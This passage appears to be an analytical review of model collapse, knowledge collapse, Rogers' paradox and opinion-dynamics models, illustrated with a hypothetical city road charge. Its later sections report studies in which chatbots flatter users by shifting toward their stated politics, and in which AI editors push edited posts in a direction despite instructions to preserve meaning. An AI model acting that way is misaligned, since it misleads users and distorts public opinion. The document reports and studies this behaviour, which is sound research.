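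Old counts of opinion go out of date more often than old arguments do. Suppose an archive contains ten equal batches of posts, each with 10% opposition to the charge, and then opposition in the city rises to 50%. Opposition across the whole archive will be 14% after one new batch and 30% after ten. A developer who wants to match current opinion would have to give the newer posts more weight, unless the older views deserve to count in their own right.

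### The effective number of sources

When many people consult the same chatbot, a developer can have plenty of current data and still very few independent sources. Suppose n people give ratings with a variance of σ², and any two ratings have a correlation of r because of the shared influence. The variance of the average rating is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

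The average of k independent ratings has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of sources, by the same formula that applied to AI judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent raters is 1,000 divided by 50.95, or about 20. Recruiting another 1,000 raters adds only 0.2 to this number, which can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 20. In a survey on an evenly divided question, the real margin of error would be about 22 percentage points instead of the 3 pollsters would report for 1,000 independent people.

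A small influence is enough to produce such a correlation. If all residents give a weight of 0.2 to a single answer drawn from the city's range of preferred charges, the correlation is 0.06, and the whole city is equivalent to about 17 independent people. Using a variety of sources helps a great deal. If the 1,000 raters split evenly among ten unrelated chatbots and the correlation of 0.05 applies only within each group, they are equivalent to 168 independent people. Actual chatbots tend to favour the same answers, so the benefit would be smaller.

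Agreement alone doesn't reduce the effective number. If 900 residents separately conclude that the charge is a good idea, they are still 900 sources.

### Sources that are shrinking or losing their independence

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, shows how an archive can remain after most new contributions stop. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, the site has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But it received only 1,442 new questions in July 2026, 99% fewer than in March 2014, its busiest month. A chatbot can still learn from the old answers, but they don't cover software released after they were written.

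AI probably explains only part of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and Techzine mentions complaints about hostile moderators. But the decline became much steeper after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to the annual figures in Relevant Audience's *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026*, questions fell 39% between 2016 and 2022, then another 92% by 2025. These figures count only new questions, so they don't measure how far answers or readership have fallen.

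In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, the researcher Sharma observes that AI systems depend on such communities while "thinning the source that created them". Programming is a relatively easy case, because a developer can often test an answer by running the code. But if residents stopped writing to the local newspaper about the charge, no test could show what they would have written.

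A source can also lose its independence as material is added to it, even if nothing is removed. *RAG Collapse* studied models that search for web pages before they answer. Its most realistic simulation repeatedly turned one of the model's answers into an article and added it to a pool that still contained all the original pages. The model then answered the same question ten times. Across 742 questions, such as which restaurants or video games are best, the share for which all ten answers named exactly the same items rose from 7% to 74%.

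Keeping the original pages gave little protection because the model increasingly relied on its own articles. In a related simulation, models cited 39% of the articles based on their own answers but only 7% of the human-written pages. Higher quality explained only part of this gap. The simulations probably overstate the danger, since nobody added new human-written pages while the model's articles accumulated. They also concern lists of recommendations, and a model might treat political arguments differently.

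The web already contains plenty of AI text for such models to find. A detector classified 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for the study's questions in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written, up from 39% in January. The detector would miss human-written articles that repeat a model's answer. *RAG Collapse* doesn't test the effect of such articles, and nobody has a good estimate of how common they are.

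Paying people to write in their own words doesn't guarantee independent answers either, as the discarded metaphors in the *Artificial Hivemind* dispute suggest. A developer who pays online raters or survey respondents could get chatbots' answers without noticing, because a multiple-choice answer contains no wording to examine.

### Labels, archives and panels

Reliable provenance labels, which record where data came from, would let developers give real data the extra weight that He and colleagues recommend. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) derives an optimal subsidy for providing provenance, but leaves faked provenance to future work. This omission is serious because a subsidy for human writing also rewards people who pass off a chatbot's writing as their own.

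Even an honest label may not show where an opinion came from, since a resident can truthfully label her letter as human-written when its reasons came from a chatbot. A useful label would record whether she had a view before she asked the chatbot, what it told her, and which observations were her own. Only she could provide most of that, and she might not remember it accurately.

Archives with reliable dates avoid this problem, since no chatbot influenced a letter from 2015. They are probably the easiest way to keep a view from being lost permanently. When Le's trigram models trained on every past corpus, no rare words disappeared from the training data, because nothing was deleted. But the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict human text, still rose by 30% to 40% over 12 generations. Privacy rules can also remove data from an archive. For example, a California law cited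 by He and colleagues lets users ask platforms to keep their personal information for only a limited time.

To measure current opinion, developers could recruit panels whose members answer without AI, perhaps under supervision. This would prevent people from copying a chatbot's answers during the survey, but it wouldn't undo the influence of earlier conversations with chatbots. Panels of people who never use chatbots would be more independent but less representative, and their members would still hear chatbots' arguments from friends. Asking people about a new issue before they have discussed it with a chatbot may be a better compromise, though pollsters would have to act quickly.

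A panel of independent people needn't be very large to measure average opinion well. Fifty such people give a better estimate than 1,000 whose answers have a correlation of 0.05. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar effect when fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model. With more than 1,024 real examples, a purely real dataset was more useful than one that combined synthetic data with ten times as many real examples.

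A panel needs more people if it is to include rare views. If 1% of residents want to close the centre to cars, a panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them, and it would take about 300 members to reduce that chance to 5%. Archives can help, because a developer can compile a list of positions from old letters and consultation reports and ask the panel about each one. Some members may recognise a view they hold but wouldn't have thought to mention. The developer would still need to recruit new panels regularly, because a panel's answers also go out of date.

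## Who keeps finding things out for themselves

Producing fresh data takes time. A delivery driver who wants to know what the city charge would do to his income can spend an evening with his receipts and the consultation report, or he can ask a chatbot and get an answer in a minute. If he does the work himself, he may post what he found, and later models can be trained on it, but if he only asks the chatbot, he has nothing new to post. Peterson's choice model was about how widely people search. Other researchers ask how many people will keep searching at all when the quality of the AI's answers depends on it.

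### Good advice and shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (February 2026) assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how road charges affect traffic and prices, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as which of the driver's customers would accept a higher delivery fee, is about one person's situation. An evening's work produces both. The driver benefits from what he learns about his own business, but the little he adds to general knowledge, perhaps in a post on a trade forum, mostly helps other people, so he ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

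In the basic model, AI supplies only context-specific advice. The more accurate the advice, the less the driver gains from his own effort, and the fewer posts the forum receives. Meanwhile, general knowledge keeps going out of date. Its precision X (one divided by the variance, so a higher number means less uncertainty) follows

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda N e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where e is each person's effort, N the number of people who pool what they learn, λ the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² the amount the world changes from one period to the next.

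General knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, since the driver can do more with his receipts if he understands how charges work. Knowledge and effort can therefore sustain each other or decline together. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for a little extra work. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice reduces general knowledge in the long run, but a community that has some never loses all of it. If it is above 4, a community with too little general knowledge loses the rest, while one with plenty can stay in a high-knowledge state only if the AI's accuracy is below a critical level. Above that level, any community eventually loses all its general knowledge.

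An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third. The exact threshold deserves little weight because it depends on how the model scores predictions. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth, so when people know very little, their chance of being correct rises with the square root of precision. If it rose in direct proportion to precision, the threshold would be 2.

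More accurate advice always helps the people who receive it today, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a mild condition, long-run welfare rises with accuracy only up to a point, if at all, and then falls. They propose that a regulator limit the accuracy of personal advice by adding random noise. If general knowledge is already low, the regulator would first withhold the advice until knowledge recovered, then allow it up to the level of accuracy that is best for long-run welfare.

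This policy leaves less room for error than it seems to. As communities grow very large, the best accuracy approaches a share of the critical accuracy that is above 80% whenever collapse is a trap. Setting the limit 25% too high would therefore cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. The calculation also averages welfare over an endless future, so the years without advice don't affect the result. Helping people pool what they learn is safer, since it always raises welfare in the basic model. However, the accuracy that a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people pooling.

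The worst result, in which welfare falls to zero, depends on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption is too strong for many everyday decisions. A chatbot that tells a nurse which bus will get her to work on time helps her even if nobody in the city understands transport policy. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that creates general knowledge itself, which it can do when a computer can verify the answer. A community then always keeps some general knowledge, though better personal advice still reduces the amount.

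### Rogers' paradox

Evolutionary theorists came across a similar problem long before chatbots. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, compared individual learners, who find out for themselves what currently works, with social learners, who copy someone else. Suppose knowing the right answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, and 5% of answers change in each generation. Individual learners get 0.7. The first person to copy them gets 0.95, because the answer is still right 95% of the time. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose answers are older. Copying stops spreading when copiers also get 0.7, which leaves everyone as well off as if copying were impossible.

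As the tutorial *Model 18* explains, this is a paradox because people commonly claim that culture benefits the populations that have it. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* finds that the paradox survives in populations with several age groups, and that, in general, escaping it requires culture to make individual learning easier or more accurate. A chatbot might meet that condition if it directs the driver to the right page of the consultation report, but it would not if it only repeats what other drivers have said.

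Le puts a language model in the place of the person whom others copy. Some people find each fact out for themselves at cost c and write what they learned. The rest ask the model and write what it told them. The developer trains the next model on all of this, and people drift towards whichever strategy pays more. If a share f of the corpus is fresh, a share u of facts change in each generation, and copying is perfect, the model's accuracy a follows

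$$a_{t+1} = (1-u)\left[f + (1-f)a_t\right], \qquad a^* = 1-c, \qquad f^* = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

where the starred values are those at equilibrium. People are indifferent between asking and finding out only when both pay 1 − c, so the model's accuracy settles at that number. With a cost of 0.3 and 5% of facts changing, the model is right 70% of the time, and about 12% of the corpus is fresh.

Making facts easier to find therefore makes the chatbot more reliable. If the council publishes its traffic counts in a simple table, more residents will look them up, and a model trained on what residents write will improve until it is again only just worth asking instead of checking the table.

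The 12% figure assumes favourable conditions. If each copy preserves only 90% of facts, the required share is 29%, or 19% even if the world never changes. In Le's simulations, the share is 32% if the model always gives the majority answer in its corpus, instead of giving each answer as often as it appears there, because a new fact then has to appear more often than the old one before the model gives it. If models write half the corpus directly, 25% of people have to find things out for themselves to make 12% of the corpus fresh.

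The strict paradox depends on finding out being equally hard for everyone. When Le spread the cost of finding out evenly between 0 and 0.6 and let models write 30% of the corpus, accuracy settled at 81%, and the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. The people who gained were those who found it hard to find things out. For example, a chatbot may help a resident who struggles to read a 300-page report a great deal, but a retired planner who enjoys such reports gains nothing from it.

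### Checking and overriding

People can also ask the model, check its answer, and do the full work only if the answer is wrong. Le shows that the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93 if each check lowers the payoff by 0.05. Whatever checkers write is correct, so the next model also improves. The equilibrium is stable because when more people check, the model gets better and checking becomes less worthwhile. The reverse happens when fewer people check.

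The formulas also give the share of people who must check, which is large. These figures assume that 5% of facts change per generation and people write the whole corpus:

| Cost of finding out | Average payoff without checking | Fresh share of the corpus without checking | Average payoff when a check costs 0.05 | People who check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 47% | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 12% | 0.93 | 68% |
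| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.90 | 47% |

If models write 30% of the corpus, the share of checkers in the middle row rises to 98%. The improvement to 0.93 therefore requires checking to be a normal part of using a chatbot. Checking stops helping once its cost exceeds c(1 − c), where c is the cost of finding out. If c is 0.3, this limit is 0.21. Le has not tested any of this with real users.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, reached similar conclusions by simulation. In their main setup, an AI system matches the average knowledge of 1,000 people after each round. Making the AI available didn't change the population's average understanding. When access was blocked whenever people would do better on their own, they relied on the AI much less, but average understanding still didn't improve. It did improve when people could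 see the AI's answer, reject it and learn for themselves, though the benefit was smaller when the world changed very fast.

The formula for this override strategy assumes that people notice every wrong answer without effort, so it probably overstates the benefit. A driver can't reject a wrong estimate of his costs unless he has some sign that it's wrong. The ability to notice may itself decline with use. In another version of the model, each time people learned from the AI, their chance of succeeding on their own fell by a tenth, so ten uses would reduce a 66% chance to 23%. Collective understanding then settled at a lower level than overriding achieved without this decline. It stayed high when people could also learn from one another, even if that took more effort, because they gradually turned away from the AI.

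### When other people bear part of the loss

Rogers' copiers end up no worse off than before, but *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a situation in which they do end up worse off. People work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing, and AI's work gets worse as more people use it.

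With one set of their numbers, a person's own work costs 2 and is worth 4.5 to the pair. AI work costs 1.5, and its value to the pair falls from 4.5 when nobody else uses AI to 2.5 when everyone does. Without AI, everyone does their own work and gets 2.5 after costs. Using AI saves a person 0.5, and their partner bears half of any loss in quality. People therefore keep switching to AI until its work is worth only 3.5, which happens when half of them use it. Everyone then gets 2.25.

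Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls when such a mixture of human and AI work replaces purely human work. People who still do their own work put in as much effort as before but get less from their partners. In equilibrium, AI users do no better than these people, so everyone is worse off. If people instead kept the whole benefit of their own work, they would stop switching to AI when quality had fallen by 0.5, and everyone would still get 2.5, as Rogers would predict. The extra damage comes from losses that people impose on others and don't take into account. Knowledge collapses for a similar reason in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, where each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small for them to consider.

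The theorem is relevant only to the extent that AI gets worse with use, as it assumes. Baumann and colleagues don't estimate how fast that happens, and developers who keep old data can slow it considerably. They also find that AI raises welfare for tasks that nobody would otherwise do. But this benefit can become a problem if people carry the habit of using AI into other tasks. In a version of the model where people must use the same strategy for two tasks, spending more time on routine work that AI does well led more of them to use it for valuable work that it does badly. A resident who gets used to having a chatbot write her emails might likewise start asking it what to think about the charge.

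### How readily people give up effort

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which knowledge collapse depends. They expect it to vary a lot, because liability, licences and reputation push doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep up their own knowledge, while curiosity and a sense of duty motivate other people. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that limits on AI precision are practical, since no company wants to degrade its own product and governments would have to coordinate, though regulators might be able to impose limits within single professions.

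Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model wrongly assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and they cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. This is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues do allow for such knowledge in an extension, though they hold the amount fixed as personal advice improves. If AI instead produces more general knowledge as its advice improves, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest, better AI could leave people knowing more even though they put less effort into learning. AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by turning the driver's notes into a clear post that other drivers can use.

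Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting public contributions such as documentation and published explanations. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. Falling activity on sites such as Stack Overflow is inconclusive, because some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats. They define elasticity as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the theory's threshold of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. A researcher would need to know how much accuracy reduces that reward before comparing the two.

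Laboratory evidence suggests that people rely more on their own judgment than Rogers' copiers do. In two experiments described in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, participants moved only 37% and 30% of the way towards other people's estimates. Giving others' estimates so little weight often makes people less accurate and loses them money. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* describes the same tendency as a consistent finding. But participants in experiments of this design make their own estimate before they see anyone else's, so the results don't show whether they would have bothered to make one if an answer had already been on the screen. People may also treat AI differently. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants gave way to an AI three times as often as to another person.

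### Opinions that nobody can check

In all these models, people gain from being right, or at least from doing work whose quality benefits others. But no later event will reveal whether the city *should* charge drivers. A single resident also gains little from getting the factual parts of the question right, because she has little chance of changing the council's decision. Many residents would never have opened the consultation report, so a chatbot's summary replaces no research of theirs, though it may replace a conversation with a neighbour.

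People have a reason to want an opinion that fits their own circumstances and values. Suppose that after careful thought, 90% of residents would support the charge and 10% would oppose it, but nobody knows in advance which group they belong to. Holding a view that fits is worth 1, and the effort of thinking it through subtracts 0.3. If the chatbot always recommends the charge, asking it is worth 0.9 on average and thinking is worth 0.7, so everyone asks and the opposition disappears. Thinking for oneself would be worth more only if the minority were larger than 30%.

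Even if a chatbot gave the two answers in the proportions 90 and 10, asking it would be worth 0.82, so people still wouldn't think for themselves. A poll would correctly find 10% opposed, but nine in ten of those opponents would have supported the charge on reflection. In practice, people often know that they are unusual. The driver's personal stake gives him good reason to suspect that advice suited to most residents won't suit him, so his view is better protected than that of someone who has never considered how the charge would affect her.

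It also matters which people still form their own views. One resident can count the vans on her street for the whole city, but her opinion of the charge can't stand in for a nurse's. Suppose the 12% of residents who still form their own views are mostly people with a lot at stake, and half of them oppose the charge. Everyone else copies a chatbot that faithfully reproduces its latest training data. If opposition starts at 10%, it will reach 39% after ten rounds and eventually approach 50%. Twelve percent may be enough fresh data to keep facts reasonably accurate but could still badly misrepresent opinion, in this case by making it look more divided than it would be if everyone thought the question through.

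Attention is another possible reward. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* models people who benefit from being listened to as well as from being well informed. Listeners prefer original opinions, which gives speakers a reason to have them and so maintains diversity. Listeners in the model have this preference because diverse opinions help them reach more accurate conclusions. On a question of values, they would need some other reason, such as enjoying an argument or wanting to understand their neighbours. Attention also goes to anyone who sounds original, including a columnist who got an unusual position from a chatbot.

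Paying people to think runs into the same difficulty. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that buyers stop checking whether work reflects real learning once checking costs more than it is worth. For example, a local newspaper editor might value a column based on a week of interviews at £300 and one from a chatbot at £100, but be able to tell them apart only half the time by checking. A check is then worth at most £100 to her. If it costs £120, she won't check, and if half the columns are of each kind, she will offer £200 for any of them. A reporter whose week of interviews costs £220 gives up, which lowers the average quality of the columns and the editor's next offer.

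The argument is most convincing where mistakes have no consequences for the person who makes them. Cao observes that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because courts punish invented citations, while online platforms reward whatever attracts attention. Political opinion is closer to the case of the platforms, because a voter faces no penalty for copying a view of the city charge, whereas a doctor can lose her licence for copying a wrong diagnosis. Of the motives that Kallel and El Louadi list, liability and licensing therefore give people little reason to research ordinary political questions themselves, which leaves curiosity, duty and reputation among friends.

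### Less knowledge with more or less variety

People's opinions can become more varied when they know less. In Le's model, people who are wrong mostly hold outdated answers, so a survey would find more disagreement when the chatbot is right 70% of the time than when it is right 93%. Checking improves knowledge partly by removing this kind of variety, which is not worth keeping.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model can produce the same pattern. It divides the population into "islands" that share knowledge internally but not with one another. People on the same island have the same information about general matters, so they make the same prediction, however much or little they know. Different islands can disagree, and the model's equations imply that they disagree more when people make less effort, because there is less evidence to correct each island's errors. For example, if Σ² is 1 and effort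 falls so that λNe drops from 2 to 0.2, the long-run precision of general knowledge falls by about half, while the typical gap between two islands' predictions nearly doubles.

When people make less effort to find things out, opinion narrows if everyone listens to the same chatbot and variety depends on what people add themselves. In the earlier model of blending, the variance of opinion settles at a level proportional to the variance of people's independent additions. If only 12% of residents add anything in each round, and their additions are no larger than before, the variance settles at 12% of the level it would reach if everyone did. The standard deviation of preferred charges would then be about a third as large, even if the chatbot were accurate about every fact.

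## Loops in which people hold on to their own views

Variety of opinion can survive even when few people add anything new, as long as people keep returning to the views they started with. The best-known account of this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. As the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, it extends the older DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average one another's latest opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen gave each person an innate opinion, which stays fixed and private, as well as an expressed opinion, which changes:

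$$x_i(t+1) = a_i\,x_i(0) + (1-a_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here a_i is the weight person i keeps on their innate opinion x_i(0), and W_ij is the share of the remaining weight that person i gives to person j.

Suppose a cyclist wants a £20 charge and a nurse wants £4, and in every round each gives the other's latest figure a weight of 0.2. The gap between them nearly disappears if each puts the remaining weight on their own latest figure, but settles at £10.67 if they put it on their original figure.

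*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* cites support for the model from experiments and real cases, including book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. All of this research predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how firmly people hold on to their views when they talk to a chatbot.

### Fixed, retrained and personalised models

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* adds a language model to this kind of loop. It concerns writing style, which it represents as the frequencies with which an author uses certain words, sentence structures and other features. Each author has a preferred style r_i that never changes and a current style p_i that does. In every round, the current style moves some of the way towards a mixture of the preferred style and the model's style q:

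$$p_i' = (1-\alpha)\,p_i + \alpha\,[(1-c)\,r_i + c\,q]$$

The conformity c is the weight on the model's style, and α sets only the speed. The author stops changing when p_i equals the mixture in the square brackets. If two authors have the same conformity and use the same model, subtracting one author's resting point from the other's gives

$$p_i - p_j = (1-c)(r_i - r_j)$$

Because the model's style cancels out, the difference between any two people shrinks to 1 − c times the difference in their preferences and no further. With a conformity c of 0.4, 60% of every difference in preferences remains, however many conversations people have.

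Retraining the model on what its users write doesn't alter this result, because they all still share one model, but it does change the norm they move towards. When everyone's text counts equally, the retrained model settles at P, the average of what users write. Averaging the users' resting points gives P = (1 − c)r̄ + cP, where r̄ is their average preferred style. So as long as c is below 1, P must equal r̄, whatever style the model began with.

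In a personalised version, each author has a separate model. A share ρ of the new text it learns from is the author's own, and the rest reflects the whole population. Differences then settle at (1 − c)/(1 − ρc) of their original size. The same formulas work for preferred charges. Here the city's average preference is £10, conformity is 0.4, and ρ is one half:

| | Cyclist | Nurse | Gap | City average |
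|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | £20 | £4 | £16 | £10 |
| Fixed model that recommends £5 | £14 | £4.40 | £9.60 | £8 |
| Shared model retrained on residents | £16 | £6.40 | £9.60 | £10 |
| Personalised models | £17.50 | £5.50 | £12 | £10 |

Retraining on users helps here because it removes the fixed model's pull towards £5 without narrowing opinion any further. This depends on the residents having preferences that the model can't change. If they instead blended from their latest views, nothing would bring them or the model back to £10.

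### When some people conform more than others

When some people conform less than others, the least conformist have more influence on a retrained model. If 10% of residents want no charge and never listen to the chatbot, while the other 90% want £10 and have a conformity of 0.8, the average preference is £9 but the model settles at £6.43. This happens because only the majority move towards the model's answer. Similarly, the most biased learners had a disproportionate influence on chains of learners.

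A fixed model can also create disagreement. Suppose everyone in the city wants a £10 charge and the chatbot recommends £5. If half the residents have a conformity of 0.8 and the other half ignore the chatbot, the city splits between people who want £6 and people who want £10. More generally, if people's conformity is unrelated to their preferences, a fixed model whose position is a distance δ from the average preference adds δ² times the variance of conformity to the variance of opinion.

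This probably explains a puzzling result in the paper's simulations, which used 100 authors and ten features of style. When the authors differed widely in how much they conformed, they ended up about a fifth less varied, measured by squared differences, with a retrained shared model than with a fixed one. The gap vanished when they all conformed equally, and doubling the range of conformity roughly quadrupled it, as the formula predicts. So the fixed model preserved more variety partly because it was further from the average author, which isn't a reason to prefer it.

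Conformity may also be a choice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models authors who gain from sounding clear and polished, lose something by departing from their own style, and enjoy being distinct from others. Each author ignores that her distinctiveness also makes everyone else more distinct, so authors who conform at all conform too much. If the three motives have weights of 3, 1 and 1, authors choose a conformity of two-thirds, although one-half would be best for the group. Variety then falls to 11% of its original level instead of 25%. The result assumes that authors' quirks are unrelated. If two authors have the same quirks, one can make the other more distinctive by conforming.

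Residents who write to the council face a similar choice. A polished letter may help the sender, while an unusual reason mostly benefits other people.

### A minority's share and the spread between people

The city's three policies don't lie on a scale of pounds, but each resident can have a probability of arguing for each policy. Before the chatbot arrives, the 10% who oppose any charge always argue for "never", and nobody else does. With a conformity of 0.4, the formulas give:

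| | An opponent argues for "never" | Another resident argues for "never" | Share of "never" in the city's posts | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100 points |
| Shared model that says "never" 10% of the time | 64% | 4% | 10% | 60 points |
| Shared model that never says "never" | 60% | 0% | 6% | 60 points |
| Personalised models, half trained on the user's own text | 77.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 75 points |

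With a faithful shared model, the minority's share stays the same, but the people in the city become much more alike. Opponents argue for "never" less often, and the other residents, who far outnumber them, argue for it just often enough to make up the difference. A developer who counted posts or a pollster who asked everyone once would see no loss, so the pollster would have to ask the same people twice. At first, everyone who said "never" would say it again, but after the loop has run, only 42% would.

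In the other shared-model case, the gap between people is the same 60 points, but the minority's share has fallen to 6%. So anyone who wants to know whether opinion is narrowing has to measure the share and the spread between people separately. Sharpening lowers the share even among anchored residents, as it did when opposition settled at 7.2%.

A view's overall share matters more to a developer who wants a model to reproduce public opinion, but how the view is spread across people matters more in politics. A view that 10% of people hold firmly can support a campaign or a party, while one that everyone voices a tenth of the time probably can't.

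*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* explicitly sets aside convergence in meaning, reasoning and perspective, so applying its model to opinion takes further assumptions. A writer can easily mix two styles in one paragraph, but a resident who argues for "never" on 64% of occasions must be undecided, inconsistent or adjusting to her audience. The model also treats preferences as fixed, which is plausible for a habit of writing long sentences but rules out persuasion. If the chatbot gives the nurse a good reason to want a £10 charge, her preferred figure changes, and nothing pulls her back to £4.

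*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) simulates AI agents that describe their beliefs to one another in words. Each underlying model distorted the strength of those beliefs in its own way. Among agents without anchors, distortions that leaned in one direction compounded into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored agents running on the same models stayed close to the beliefs they should have held. Because the agents were not people, the simulations test the mechanism but not how firmly people hold on to their views.

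### When AI edits what people say to one another

A chatbot can also influence a resident who never uses one, by changing the posts she reads. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still tended to push posts in a particular direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Their stated opinions only partly predicted the direction. Models expressed a favourable view of atheism when asked directly, but pushed other people's posts against it. Classifiers scored the opinions in the posts, so it is less certain that human readers would notice the same changes.

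The paper then puts an AI editor between the people in a Friedkin–Johnsen network. The editor leaves a post at its neutral point ν unchanged and moves every other post towards ν, keeping a fraction m of the distance. If everyone keeps the same weight a on their innate opinion, and influence is balanced so that nobody has more of it than anybody else, the average opinion x̄ settles where

$$\bar{x} = a\,\bar{x}(0) + (1-a)\,[m\,\bar{x} + (1-m)\,\nu]$$

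Solving for x̄ gives the total shift:

$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}(0) = \frac{1-a}{a+(1-a)(1-m)} \times (1-m)\,(\nu - \bar{x}(0))$$

The part after the multiplication sign is the bias from editing everyone's original opinion once. The fraction before it can exceed 1 because readers move towards edited posts and then write their own, which the AI edits again.

If the average resident wants a £10 charge, the editor's neutral point is £15 and m is 0.9, one round of editing adds 50p. If residents keep a weight of 0.6 on their original views, the long-run shift is only 31p. At a weight of 0.3 it is 95p, and at 0.1 it is £2.37. The shift cannot exceed £5, the gap between the average resident's preferred charge and the neutral point.

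In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used an AI editor, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This ratio can be large just because the one-off bias is tiny, so we can't tell from it how far opinion moved. But it suggests that a bias too small to notice in one post could matter across a network.

This shifts the average and may involve no narrowing. If everyone in the city hears the same mixture of posts, the gap between two residents settles at its original size multiplied by a, with or without the editor. But the editor narrows the gap between groups that never talk to each other. Suppose the members of a cycling club and a drivers' forum start an average of £16 apart and hear only from their own side. Without the editor, the groups would stay £16 apart. With a at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the editor reduces the gap to £13,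 because it acts as a neighbour that both groups share.

Platforms can easily change the direction of such a bias. The paper audited X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the chatbot Grok to add context, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, where the figure was only 35%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a single guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives.

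### Models that mirror their users

Personalised models in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* can preserve differences but never enlarge them, because the most they can do is repeat an author's own style. A flattering chatbot might go further and exaggerate what its user thinks. Let a chatbot place its answer k times as far from the city's average as the user's current view is. Differences between residents then settle at

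$$\frac{1-c}{1-ck}$$

of their original size. With a conformity of 0.4, a k of 0 gives the familiar 60%, and a k of 1 preserves every difference in full. At 1.5, differences grow by half, which would put the cyclist and the nurse £24 apart. At 2.5 or more, they never stop growing. So whether personalisation narrows or polarises opinion depends on whether models fall short of their users' views, match them or exaggerate them.

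Models shift their answers toward their users' views. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. When they told a model that the user was liberal or conservative, its answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Telling it the user's race, gender, age or education made little difference. Changes in wording, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", reversed the side that the model supported in 17% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4% for closed ones. According to Agência FAPESP, all 21 models in a Brazilian test also adjusted their answers to the user's declared side.

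Models can keep moving toward a user's position during a conversation, but how far they move can depend heavily on the user's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models adopted the position of left-wing users 48% of the time on the first turn and 82% by the fifth. For radical-right users, the figures were 9% and 19%. A left-wing user therefore mostly gets agreement, while a radical-right user mostly gets disagreement. If both affect real users, personalisation would protect left-wing users' views much better than those of radical-right users.

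*AI Pandering* (2026), which used language models to play the users, found that ChatGPT and Grok converged on a user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, most strongly when the user's views were extreme. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users of different ideologies. None of these audits measured what happens to a person's opinion.

### Whether flattery drives people apart

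*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with chatbots designed to flatter made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots designed to challenge them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. But the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

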